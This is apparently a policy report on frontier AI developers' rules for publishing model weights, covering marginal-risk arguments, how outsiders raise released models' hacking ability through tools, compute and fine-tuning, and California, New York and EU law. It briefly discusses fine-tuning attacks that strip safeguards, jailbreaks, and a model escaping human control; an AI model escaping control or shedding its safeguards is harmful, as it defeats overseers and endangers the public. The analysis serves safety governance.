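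*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to this argument on the grounds that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's share should be only three to ten times smaller than the total risk. A reply disputes this with an example of three developers whose risks are independent and 80 per cent each. With two of them, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 96 per cent (1 − 0.2²), and the third raises it by only 3.2 percentage points, to 99.2 per cent (1 − 0.2³).

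The reply's arithmetic is correct, but the example makes marginal risk look like a worse guide, because a standard based on it is most lenient when total risk is highest. If each developer's risk were 1 per cent, the third would add almost a full percentage point. At 80 per cent each, the third would add only about three points because its rivals are so dangerous too, so a developer 80 times as dangerous would seem only about three times as bad.

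### Which baseline?

For the table, suppose the best hosted model would enable 25 attacks a year without safeguards and one with them. The hypothetical model adds between zero and 16 attacks, depending on what it is compared with.

| Baseline | Attacks a year at the baseline | Attacks the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 16 |
| Tools of 2021, assuming they gave these attackers no real help | 0 | 16 |
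| Best hosted model, with its safeguards | 1 | 15 |
| Best hosted model, judged by ability alone | 25 | 0 |
| Best open model | 15 | 1 |

The most misleading comparison is with the abilities of hosted models. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing open models with existing tools and proprietary models, which is reasonable if the tester measures what attackers can actually get from a hosted service. But an open model can score below the best hosted model on every test and still be the most dangerous model that people can run without filters or monitoring. Such a model would not receive the most intensive testing, which Tse and colleagues reserve for open models that outperform the best closed ones.

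Comparing a model with the tools available in a fixed year prevents the baseline from rising. OpenAI kept its 2021 baseline for biology in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the May 2026 document on legal requirements. Anthropic uses the best models of 2023 for its threshold on novel weapons. Fixed baselines make the risk rating more reliable, but a company can undo much of that benefit if it then counts its rivals' models when deciding which safeguards are sufficient. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently specify which kind of baseline they use, and recommends that they do.

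### Do attackers really switch?

The figure of one extra attack assumes that the other 15 attackers would all use the existing model if the new one stayed private. Williams and colleagues name three conditions for this sort of reasoning about misuse: attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both.

If five of the 15 have never heard of the existing model or lack the hardware to run it, publishing the new one adds six attacks instead of one, which is three times the limit. This is quite plausible if the new model comes from a famous company or runs on a cheaper computer. The two models might also have different strengths, so that a person using both succeeds where either alone would fail. A developer that relies on marginal risk should therefore test how easy each model is to obtain and run, and what people can do with both together.

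Switching matters much less for accidents and loss of control. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control. Adding a second such model roughly doubles the risk. Google's rules partly reflect this difference. At its critical levels for AI research, Google lists other companies' models as a reason to accept weaker security, but not as a factor in judging deployment safeguards. OpenAI's clause covers all its categories, including self-improvement.

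### Published models stay in the baseline

Other companies can cite an existing model with weak safeguards as a reason to relax their own. If that model is hosted, its developer can later fix the safeguards and remove that reason, but if the model is published, the reason is permanent. A bar set by comparison with the best open model therefore becomes more permissive with each stronger release and almost never becomes stricter.

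One company's open-weight release can also loosen several other companies' rules. Once anyone releases the weights of a model that reaches one of Google's critical capability levels, Google can treat any security as adequate for its own models of similar ability. GLM-5.3 may already have had this effect for hacking, if Google judges that it has reached the critical level. This is reasonable up to a point, because guarding a model closely does little good when anyone can download an equally capable one. But it gives the least cautious developer a lasting influence over how well other companies protect their weights.

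The harm from an existing model can fall as defences improve. If software companies fix most of the flaws that the model can find, it may enable three attacks a year instead of 15. A new model that finds different flaws would then add far more than one attack a year. A developer should therefore measure the existing model's effect again at the time of the new release rather than reuse last year's figure.

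### Use of the clauses so far

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models was an additional test before release. The model was below the High capability threshold, so there were no High safeguards to relax and the clause on competitors did not apply.

If OpenAI used that clause, the public should find out, because the clause requires OpenAI to acknowledge the change. Anthropic's Risk Reports should disclose any heavy reliance on marginal risk, and Meta's preparedness reports should describe how it tested a model. Google makes no comparable promise, so it could take a rival's model into account without outsiders knowing.

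### A stricter rule for the strongest open model

Developers could keep the sensible part of the argument that a release adds little risk when similar models are already available by restricting which models it covers. A model that would become the most dangerous one available for download would have to stay within the risk limit when measured against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021. The developer could still argue that a release adds little risk if the model is no more dangerous than an existing open model after the developer has retrained both.

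The invented model would fail this test, because it would lead to 16 attacks a year and the limit is two. A slightly weaker version that equalled the existing model could pass, if it was no easier to obtain or run and added nothing in combination. Small increases would no longer accumulate, because no release justified by its marginal risk could raise the maximum.

If a company followed this rule, a less careful rival would sometimes publish first, but the company could then release an equally strong model. It would give up being first to release the most dangerous open model, which is a reasonable sacrifice for a company that says it wants to prevent catastrophes.

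## Whether one assessment before release is enough

A developer can compare a new model with the best open one on release day, but people will keep making both more capable without changing the released weights, by improving the software around them, using more computing power and finding better ways to retrain copies. The frameworks rely partly on later checks to catch what the first assessment missed, but most of those checks can reduce risk only while the developer runs the model.

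### What the developers promise to do later

Google watches for incidents once a model is in use ("post-market monitoring") and may revise its safeguards and safety case in response. Meta keeps checking whether its safeguards work and updates a preparedness report when something materially changes its earlier assessment, such as a major incident. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models, covering their abilities, their safeguards and how well the safeguards work. For models subject to EU law, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable ones.

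| Later step | What it can change for a hosted model | What it can change for published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Google's monitoring and revised safety cases | Filters, user access, or whether Google keeps offering the model | Google's own assessment and its decisions about later models |
| Meta's monitoring and updated reports | Refusals, filters and monitoring | The public record, plus a corrected version that people may ignore |
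| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Classifiers, access rules and jailbreak patches | The public record, if Anthropic ever published weights |
| OpenAI's six-monthly check | Classifiers and account restrictions | The public record |

A record can still be useful. If Meta reported that an open model had become much better at hacking, software companies could fix vulnerabilities sooner and other developers could reconsider similar releases. But attackers would also learn from the warning which model to download.

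A developer can monitor much less of an open-weight model's use once people run their own copies, so six months without a reported incident would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

Some of the wording fits published weights badly. OpenAI may skip its six-monthly update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. Read literally, this exception could excuse OpenAI from updating indefinitely, because published weights never change. Another rule requires an update if something materially undermines the case for accepting the risk. OpenAI gives further training as an example, so improvements made by outsiders should probably count too. It is also unclear whether Anthropic would still treat a model as "publicly deployed" if it had published the weights and then stopped hosting the model.

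### How the same weights become more dangerous

Better tools are the cheapest improvement. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, gave an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters 36 capture-the-flag challenges from a competition for high-school students. It solved 58 per cent in a single attempt. The researchers then allowed themselves eight hours on one H100 chip, which cost less than $36, and no help from experts or stronger models. They tried five methods:

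- letting the model attempt each challenge again
- giving it more rounds of commands in each attempt
- having it rewrite its own instructions after each failure
- training it on 33 of its own successful solutions
- having it redesign the steps it follows.

The best result was at least 81 per cent, more than 40 per cent above the starting score. Rewriting the instructions helped most. The gains were largest where an attacker can start again after each failure, which is rarely possible against a live system.

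A model can also use more computing power at run time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it can write out more reasoning or explore more possible solutions before it answers, which sometimes lets a small model beat a larger one. The benefit depends heavily on the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured it in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* by giving six hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than testers normally allow.

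| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Larger limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

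The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. The results for hacking are more worrying. All ten models in a related set of tests were still improving at 50 million tokens on 71 capture-the-flag challenges, so the testers had not found the limit of any of them. Newer models generally reached higher scores with large budgets, so a test with a small budget may underestimate them by more than it does older models.

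McFadyen and colleagues also found that repeated attempts at questions in Humanity's Last Exam raised a model's score by 25 points when it was told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it wasn't. Hackers usually get this kind of feedback, because an exploit either works or fails. Someone planning a biological attack may have to wait for a slow experiment with ambiguous results.

Further training can add abilities that better tools would not. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), training on synthetic examples raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a set of hacking challenges from 2.0 to 7.7 per cent. Gains from such training vary widely, from almost nothing for gpt-oss to a more than doubled score for GLM-5.3.

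People can also combine models. Suppose a project has five steps, and an open model succeeds 90 per cent of the time at four of them but only 20 per cent of the time at the fifth. Its chance of finishing is

0.9⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 13 per cent

If another model can do the fifth step 80 per cent of the time, the chance of completing the task rises to about 52 per cent. That model might be a hosted one with good safeguards, if the fifth step looks harmless on its own. Meta writes that it "may" test for this by splitting a task between models. It would be better to make this test routine before an open release, because the developer can't know which models people will have a year later.

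### How much margin does an open release need?

In both its governance document and its main framework, OpenAI treats the results of a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. It adds "appropriate safety margins" but gives no figure for them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that a safety test is meant to find an upper bound, and this objection is hardest to answer for published weights.

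The table uses the measured gains to estimate roughly how low a model would have to score on release day to remain, after a similar gain, below the 75 per cent at which Meta begins harder hacking tests. It uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because percentages are awkward to compare. A model at 90 per cent, for example, can't double its score.

| Improvement | Before | After | Increase in odds | Highest score on release day |
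|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues' $36 of computing | 58% | At least 81% | At least 3.1 times | 49% |
| Z.ai's training of GLM-5.3 | 24.4% | 54.4% | 3.7 times | 45% |
| *Cyber-Zero*'s training | 2.0% | 7.7% | 4.1 times | 42% |

A score of 75 per cent means odds of 3 to 1. For the last row, dividing 3 by 4.1 gives odds of about 0.73, or a score of 42 per cent. If better tools and further training each tripled the odds independently, the release-day score would have to be 25 per cent or lower to keep the later score from exceeding 75 per cent.

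These figures show the size of the problem but would make a poor rule, because they come from different tests and the GLM scores measure progress towards an exploit rather than complete successes. Meta already allows ten attempts and fine-tunes the model in its own testing, so its margin needs to cover only what outsiders will achieve beyond that. That margin could still be large. Google acknowledges the general problem when it writes that other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing them.

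Anthropic's experience suggests that developers can't calculate the margin precisely. Its first policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", meant to keep a model from reaching a dangerous level of capability between tests. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. Some of its tests had also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, and it could correct the tests in the next round. A developer that found such a mistake after publishing the weights could not recall them.

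The margin in Google's alert thresholds only has to last until the next assessment, but a margin for an open model has to last as long as attackers find the model worth improving. That may be a year or two for a large model, since attackers will usually move on to something better. A small model that runs on an ordinary laptop could stay useful to them for longer.

Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number of attempts and rounds until scores stop rising, and showing that they have. This would be a good minimum standard for open releases, although it would be expensive to meet for hacking, because all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Meta comes close. It gives a model that works in several steps a token budget up to either its maximum context length (how much text it can take in at once) or the point where performance levels off. The context length is the wrong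 place to stop for an open release, because McFadyen and colleagues got models past it simply by having them summarise their earlier work.

OpenAI also promises to record the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting a risk might no longer hold. The company can use this list to decide when to step in on a hosted model, but it should treat each likely condition as a reason not to release a model openly.

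### Who is responsible for a stranger's version?

Meta presumes that a frontier model with a minor modification, which can include fine-tuning or new tools, has the same risk rating as the original and needs at least equivalent safeguards. This makes sense for Meta's own variants, because its product teams can't escape the safeguards by making a small change. It works less well for versions made by outsiders, who don't have to keep the safeguards. Modified versions of a model rated moderate also keep that rating, even though it may no longer be accurate. Meta does not define a minor modification, but a change made with $36 of computing would surely seem to qualify. Larger changes can require a new preparedness report, but only when Meta releases the modified model.

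It would be fairer to divide responsibility by the cost of the modification. The original developer should answer for cheap modifications, because it can predict and test for them. Anyone who spends millions making a model more dangerous should assess the result before sharing it. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed, would have drawn a similar line. According to Wei and colleagues, it covered versions fine-tuned with up to a set amount of computing power.

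Licences do little to fill the gap, because many are permissive. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) lists models under Apache 2.0 (gpt-oss and Qwen 3.5), a modified MIT licence (Kimi K2.5) and Meta's own community licence (Llama 3.3). OpenAI also published a usage policy for gpt-oss, but the company can't revoke access from anyone who ignores it. A licence could require anyone who shares a modified version to describe the changes and publish safety tests. Criminals would ignore this requirement, though companies with a reputation to protect would mostly comply.

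Hosting sites have more practical power, since most people look for models in a few places. A site could remove versions advertised as never refusing, which would make them harder for novices to find. But a dangerous version with an innocent description would be hard to spot among thousands of others. Developers could help by regularly testing the most popular modified versions of their models and reporting the dangerous ones. This is one of the few steps after release that could reduce the risk a little.

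### Defenders and outside researchers

Defenders can use the same improvements. A better way of prompting an open model to find software flaws also helps companies fix them, and Meta has published tools such as AutoPatchBench to support this work. This argument is reasonable for hacking, provided that people install the fixes, but weak for biology, where a defence may take years. Wallace and colleagues therefore call for more investment in society's resilience to both kinds of threat, but a developer should not count defences that do not exist yet.

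Publication also lets outsiders find problems the developer missed. Within two months of the gpt-oss release, *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) described several ways the smaller model fails and showed how attackers could exploit them. This extra scrutiny was useful because OpenAI had not included that model in its malicious fine-tuning.

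Finding a flaw after release helps more when the model's users want it fixed. If a flaw makes a model delete a user's files, the user will gladly switch to a corrected version, but people who exploit a flaw to get help with a weapon will keep the old one. Open study therefore does more to prevent accidents than misuse, although it can help the developer improve the next model in both cases.

### Releasing in stages

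A developer can learn some of this before the release becomes irreversible. It could give the model to a few vetted testers, then host it for the public, then let customers fine-tune it on the developer's servers, and finally publish the weights. Each stage gives outsiders more ways to improve the model while the developer can still withdraw it. A developer that only delays the release, as xAI did with its older Grok models, learns much less about what retraining could do.

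The fine-tuning stage would be the most informative. If Meta's own training brought a model to 50 per cent on a hacking test and the best customer version reached 65 after three months, Meta would know that its upper bound was roughly 15 points too low. It could then use a wider safety margin, remove some of the dangerous ability or keep the model hosted instead of releasing the weights. For a fair comparison, Meta would have to pay skilled outsiders to fine-tune the model for hacking, because ordinary customers have little reason to do so and malicious ones would hide their best results.

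The developer should also decide in advance which results would stop the next stage. Z.ai apparently did not do this during its two-week delay of GLM-5.3. Meta is better placed to do so, because its five kinds of deployment range from internal use to open release, and its preparedness reports must include evidence of risks from earlier deployments. However, Meta does not require a model to go through the stages in order or to spend a minimum time in each.

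## Whether the law requires written criteria for open release

The laws in California, New York and the European Union do not require a developer to write down the conditions under which it would publish a model's weights. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but some now have legal force. California requires the largest developers to publish a framework and can fine them for breaking it, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The European Union imposes similar duties, which a code of practice spells out.

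### Who has to comply

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act followed on 19 December. Lawmakers then rewrote it to resemble SB 53, and New York's governor signed the new version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The European AI Act is older and applies to more models.

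| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | European AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Computing used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption of "systemic risk" |
| Revenue above which a developer needs a framework | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | No minimum |
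| Exemption for open models | None | None | From some paperwork, but not for models with systemic risk |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American computing threshold is high enough to miss important open models. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b for 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. Even at full speed, that comes to

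2.1 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations

or less than a tenth of the American threshold. Meta's Muse Spark Open is much larger, but it uses only 42 billion of its parameters at a time. By the usual rule of thumb, Meta would have needed about 400 trillion tokens of text to reach 10²⁶ operations. It may have passed the threshold anyway, because reinforcement learning and fine-tuning count too.

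A developer below the revenue limit doesn't need a framework in either state, even if its model is above the computing threshold. It only has to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's legislature accepts in the findings at the start of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

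### Publishing weights counts as deployment

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Modification and copying describe a download better than an API. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition. Neither law counts access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model as deployment, so a company could send weights to a testing laboratory without deploying the model. The European Act's recitals list both direct downloads and APIs as ways to put a model on the market.

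New York's law exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities and a public research consortium, but not open-source developers. European law exempts open models from only some technical documentation requirements, and only if the developer publishes the weights under a licence that lets people use, modify and share the model freely. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. A model with systemic risk loses the exemption, and its developer has to assess and reduce severe risks as it would for a hosted model.

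California requires a large developer's framework to cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, and how the company reviews these before deciding to deploy a model. A framework that ignored a planned open release would therefore be hard to defend. But the company can describe one procedure for all deployments and leave the rest to its executives. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the July 2025 draft did "not prescribe any particular standards" for these plans. The final law doesn't either. New York requires slightly more, since a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic.

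Both states also require a transparency report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarize its risk assessments and their results, and is due by the day of release. A model card is enough, so Meta could have met this requirement for Muse Spark Open without the full evaluation report it promised for later.

The rule, like several company frameworks, is weaker when a company hosts a model first and publishes the weights later. If xAI published Grok 3's weights unchanged, the model would be neither new nor modified, so xAI could argue that it didn't need to produce a new report. The lawmakers probably didn't intend this.

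### Weight security ends at publication

Both American laws require large developers to explain how they protect "unreleased model weights" from theft and tampering. Similarly, the European code of practice's security duties end when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The code also exempts a model from these duties if a more capable one is already available for download.

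The laws therefore avoid an ambiguity in the company frameworks, where a duty to guard a dangerous model's weights might also forbid publishing them. Under the laws, the decision to release a model instead depends on its risk assessment and the safeguards against misuse.

The rules on reporting incidents also fit theft better than open release. In California, reportable incidents include unauthorised access to, or modification of, a model's weights that leads to death or injury. Someone who modifies a model to remove its refusals under a permissive licence has probably done nothing unauthorised. The developer would still have to report a catastrophe caused with the altered model, within 15 days of discovery in California and 72 hours in New York, but a developer that can't see how people use their copies may not learn that its model was involved.

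### Which risks count

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. The definition excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore argue that a textbook already provides the same information, but it can't cite a rival's chatbot for this purpose. This usefully limits the marginal risk argument, because developers can't use each open release to justify the next one.

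California's definition, which New York copied, treats hacking more weakly, counting a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal downloads a model and closely directs it through an attack on a hospital, the attack might fall outside the definition, however much the model helped. Company frameworks generally cover that case, but a developer that did only what California requires could ignore it, even though the risk matters a great deal for open weights.

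### OpenAI's compliance document

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to show how it meets these rules. It is OpenAI's official framework under California's law and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the European code.

OpenAI's framework sets no separate criteria for publishing weights and does not explain how publication would change the assessment. Its only guidance on how to release a model is that OpenAI chooses safeguards "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". If the residual risk is still unacceptable, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further measures.

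The phrase comes from the European code, which in the same sentence also asks for safeguards that hold up under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks. OpenAI's summary leaves that part out. A fuller version for regulators may include it, but the public can't check.

OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is a bigger problem. OpenAI thinks monitoring a model in use may be a better way to handle risks such as influence campaigns than testing it beforehand. That is reasonable for ChatGPT, but a downloadable model would get neither thorough testing before release nor effective monitoring afterward.

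OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework is more useful here than its newer document, because it at least suggests testing a fine-tuned version of a model before publishing the weights. OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, but it designates only the newer one as its framework under California law. If OpenAI published the weights of a model rated High, it would break the ban that readers can infer from the Preparedness Framework, but California might have to sue under the newer document, which is vaguer.

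Other developers' published frameworks vary widely. xAI's June 2026 edition contains the same phrase about release strategy, also without criteria. Meta assumes that attackers will retrain an open model, Google includes its clause on benefits, and Anthropic covers only theft. Any of these approaches could fit within California's ten topics.

The European code might eventually require more, but it is voluntary. Meta, the largest American publisher of open weights, declined to sign it in 2025. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, but it can demonstrate compliance another way.

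### A precise promise is easier to break

The strongest provision in both American laws allows fines against a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework. Before, a company that ignored its published policy risked little more than bad press. Now, if a framework includes a written rule on open release, the state attorney general could bring a case to enforce it.

Unfortunately, this also gives companies a reason to write vaguely. Suppose one company has promised never to publish a model that leads to more than two successful attacks a year, and another has promised to publish only if the benefits outweigh the risks. If both publish the invented model, which leads to 16 attacks a year once its weights are public, the first has clearly broken its framework and the second probably hasn't, so the company with the more careful policy faces the greater legal risk.

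The fines are also small. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a million-dollar penalty is less than one per cent of that.

A company could also change its rule before a release. Both states give a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reasons for it. Read literally, this would let a company drop a restriction, publish the weights the next day and explain the change four weeks later. The transparency report due at release might reveal the change, but too late to stop the release, so for open weights the explanation should come first.

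### The White House accord

Federal policy relies on voluntary cooperation. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, both describe its four layers of control:

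- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

Neither account of the two-page accord mentions a provision on open weights. The first layer would be hard to apply to a downloaded model. The outside auditor could be more useful if the company asked for a review of the planned release before publishing the weights. Otherwise, the auditor might confirm that every internal control worked but have no say in whether the company should have released the weights.

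The accord adds no legal requirements. Its signatories accept that turning the steps into law later may make sense, although Mascellino reports that Trump told journalists AI firms should police themselves. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could cover open release at those meetings.

A separate executive order from June set up voluntary government reviews. Companies can give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before public release, according to CGTN (2026). That timing suits open weights, but officials finished the review framework by 1 August without saying whether they would publish it (Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. A start-up planning an open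 release has particular reason to be unhappy, because it can't prepare for a test it hasn't seen.

### Should written criteria be compulsory?

Hardly anyone has argued for or against a legal duty to write criteria specifically for open release. The debate is mostly about regulating frontier AI in general, and those arguments only partly apply to such a duty.

In SB 53, California's legislature argued for legal requirements on the grounds that the leading developers already published frameworks, but not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, and the Assembly's analysis lists Anthropic among its supporters. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants to go further and let the government "block the release" of systems that pose an unacceptable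 risk to national security, CGTN reports. His argument is strongest for open weights, because penalizing a developer afterward can't undo the release.

California and New York both considered a legal limit on releasing risky models, but neither enacted one. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from making a model available to the public if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The ban also covered certain modified versions, which made it especially demanding for open releases. New York's original RAISE Act had a similar ban, but lawmakers removed it in negotiations with the governor (*Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements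 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That is a fair complaint about a word like "unreasonable", but it supports clearer criteria as much as fewer duties.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted amendments. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, praised Trump's 2025 AI plan for removing regulatory obstacles and "embracing open-source development" (White House, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan*, 2025). The administration also prefers one federal law to different rules in each state, which Pozza, Scott and White describe as in tension with New York's Act. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a weak federal standard could remove even the present duties.

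The best argument for discretion is that better tests and safeguards would soon make any legal threshold outdated. California implicitly accepts this by requiring a state department to review the law's main definitions every year.

But this is an argument against putting the threshold itself in the law. A state could instead require each large developer to write its own, by adding open release as an eleventh topic that its framework must cover. The developer would have to state how it tests a retrained version of its model, which results would stop publication and who decides. It could still set the threshold high or low, and change it, as long as it explained the change before publishing any weights.

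If the law required written criteria for open release, some companies would write criteria too loose to stop any release, so a regulator would need the power to reject them. New York may be the best place to try such a requirement. Its Act already requires detail, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the rulemaking authority of the state's Department of Financial Services as broad, although the department would have to show that this authority covers the content of a framework.
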